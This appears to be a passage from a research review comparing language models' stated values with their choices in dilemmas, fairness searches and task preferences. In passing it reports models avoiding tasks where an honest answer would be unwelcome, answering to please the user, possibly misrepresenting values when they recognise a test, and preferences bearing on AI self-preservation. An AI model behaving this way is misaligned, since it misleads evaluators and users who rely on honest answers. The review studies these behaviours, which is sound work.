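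The general answers GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about their values did not predict their choices in the dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but first in the dilemmas. The correlation between stated and revealed rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, a correlation needs to be about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the negative signs are little evidence that the rankings are opposed.

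A likely reason is that the general questions leave out how much is at stake. A choice between privacy and care could involve reading a stranger's medical file to save a life, or to send a birthday card. The dilemmas specify the stakes, but each action usually involves several values, so the results may also overstate how much the model values privacy. If the action that protects privacy is often the more honest or cautious one, a model that chooses it for honesty or caution will appear to favor privacy.

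Chiu and colleagues found that models' revealed rankings were more consistent across five kinds of setting than their stated rankings were across five wordings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.76 for revealed rankings and 0.55 for stated ones, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.63. A tie-break rule can be just as consistent, so there is stronger evidence that the revealed rankings reflect values in the finding that many of the revealed priorities predicted risky behaviour on HarmBench, a separate test of harmful requests.

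### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

Chiu and colleagues allowed no neutral answers in either part. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and the same 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas, but varied whether a model could also answer "equal" or "depends". On the general questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. In the dilemmas, models differed even more by family. The Llama models still mostly chose a side, while versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers nearly every time.

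They compared the rankings under three arrangements:

| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

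When a model can decline to rank two values in the abstract, the rankings it does give better predict its forced choices in dilemmas. Much of the apparent gap between what models say and what they choose therefore came from forcing answers to the general questions. The wording may account for some of the improvement in prediction, because the new questions were about which value should take priority when two conflict, whereas the original set also included questions about how the model acts in practice.

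Under the arrangement with neutral answers only in the general questions, more capable models also tended to have a smaller gap. Across 16 models with a score on a general capability index, the rank correlation between capability and agreement was 0.58. The correlation was slightly negative under the other two arrangements, and 16 models are too few for much confidence in any of these figures.

Mahajan and colleagues left all neutral answers out of the rankings, which helps to explain both the rise and the fall. They ranked stated values by the share of decisive comparisons each one won. Suppose truthfulness wins 90 of 100 decisive comparisons, while creativity beats adaptability once and gets a neutral answer in every other comparison. Creativity then ranks above truthfulness because its single decisive answer gives it a 100% share.

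The rankings become unreliable when neutral answers are common. The general questions produced 1,200 answers, 150 involving each value. A model that is neutral 48% of the time gives about 78 decisive answers per value, which is plenty. The researchers dropped models that were neutral more than 99% of the time from the comparison. A model at that cutoff gives only one or two decisive answers per value.

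The same thing happens in the dilemmas, which weakens any correlation. If the two true rankings correlated at 0.7, but only a tenth of the variation in the revealed ranking was real and the rest noise, the expected correlation would be about 0.7 × √0.1, or 0.22. The near-zero results are therefore weak evidence that the models' stated and revealed values conflict. They mostly show that many models don't rank values strictly when they can avoid it.

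Excluding "equal" answers also discards information that the formula for ties Chen and colleagues used in training could take into account. "Depends" is different because it may mean that the answer depends on the stakes. Mahajan and colleagues exclude both answers because a ranking full of ties is hard to correlate with anything, but they recommend that future work model neutral answers explicitly.

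Even a correlation of 0.7 shows only that a model ranks its values, not that it has exchange rates between them. To find those rates, an auditor would have to vary the stakes in a dilemma, such as the number of patients who lose their treatment, and see when the model changes its choice.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models' choices match their stated values by giving each model its own stated ranking and telling it always to follow the higher value. This often reduced agreement, and did so consistently in Claude models. The instruction forbids any trade-off, so a model whose choices depend on how much is at stake will depart from it. The list may also have been too long to follow. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Andy Liu and colleagues built a tool, ConflictScope, to generate conflicts between values. In that study, similar instructions improved agreement by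 about 23% with three values and about 4% with six. Liu and colleagues also found that models moved from "protective" values towards "personal" ones when they could answer freely instead of picking one of two options.

Developers' own rules don't settle some conflicts between values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested 12 leading models on more than 300,000 such conflicts and compared their responses with model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Where the models disagreed most, they violated the specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The paper traces many of these cases to principles that contradict each other or are too vague to decide between two responses. Model families also settled such conflicts in systematically different ways. When the written rules don't favour either side,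 a model's regular choice shows its developer which default it has learned, but not how strongly it would hold to it.

### A short search for a model's view of fairness

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, built each pair to narrow down a single number. They assumed that a model judges a disaster-relief plan by the harm *s* it does to each group, combined as

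M_p = (Σ w_g s_g^p)^(1/p),

where *w* is a group's known weight and *p* is the number they want to find. At p = 1, this is the average harm, as a utilitarian would count it. As *p* grows, the worst-off group counts for more, and at infinity only that group counts.

Suppose two groups have equal weight. One plan does 4 units of harm to each, and the other does 1 unit to one group and 6 to the other. The unequal plan has the lower average harm, 3.5, but leaves one group worse off. Someone with a *p* of about 1.6 would find the plans equally bad. Choosing the equal plan implies a higher *p*, and choosing the unequal plan implies a lower one. Each answer narrows the range of possible values for *p*, as in the search for the value of a commuter's hour.

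The method needed ten questions or fewer on average, and never more than 25. But its result depended on where the search began. Becquey and colleagues ran it 100 times from each end of the range with GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. In the disaster scenario, the results for all four models were roughly utilitarian when the search began at p = 1 and tended to be more egalitarian when it began at infinity.

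Becquey and colleagues suspect that the models take the first questions as a hint about what the user wants to hear. Whatever the cause, the method is precise here but not robust. The search stops within a tiny margin of error, but that margin is valid only if the model has one fixed *p* and answers every question by it. They ran the search from both ends, which is an easy way to test this assumption, and found that it doesn't hold.

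### From test answers to behaviour

Most of these experiments ask a question with no surrounding task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured how exchange rates change when the same choices appear in different settings, such as a school, a video blog or the discussion site Reddit. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. In the school setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video-blog setting and for none in the other settings.

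A shift of that size would reverse many near-equal trade-offs but usually not a tenfold difference. However, rankings were least stable for human life and self-preservation, the subjects of the most alarming exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*. Only the Reddit setting gave more unusual results than the neutral wording common in earlier studies. An auditor who wants to know how a model will behave in a school should therefore question it in a school setting.

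In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work, and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The tasks they chose were also shorter when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing lists, than when it was creative. This looks more like a trade-off than a simple habit of picking the shorter option, which would have applied equally to both kinds of work. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

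*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives less reason to expect forced choices to predict behaviour. It fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.6-Plus, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. A model can evidently make orderly choices without being motivated to act on them. The two studies are compatible, because a model may show a steady preference between tasks it is about to perform without working harder for an outcome it ranked highly in a questionnaire.

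Models might also answer differently because they recognise a test. Chiu and colleagues prefer dilemmas to direct questions partly because a capable model could misrepresent its values when asked about them. Mahajan and colleagues cite Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that models' survey answers show a human-like bias towards socially desirable responses. That is a reason to distrust direct answers, but a two-option dilemma about an AI system deceiving its overseers is also an obvious test. None of these experiments measured whether the models recognised that they were being tested. A researcher could do so by placing the same trade-off in a questionnaire and in a realistic task, then comparing the choices of models that did and didn't identify each one as a test.
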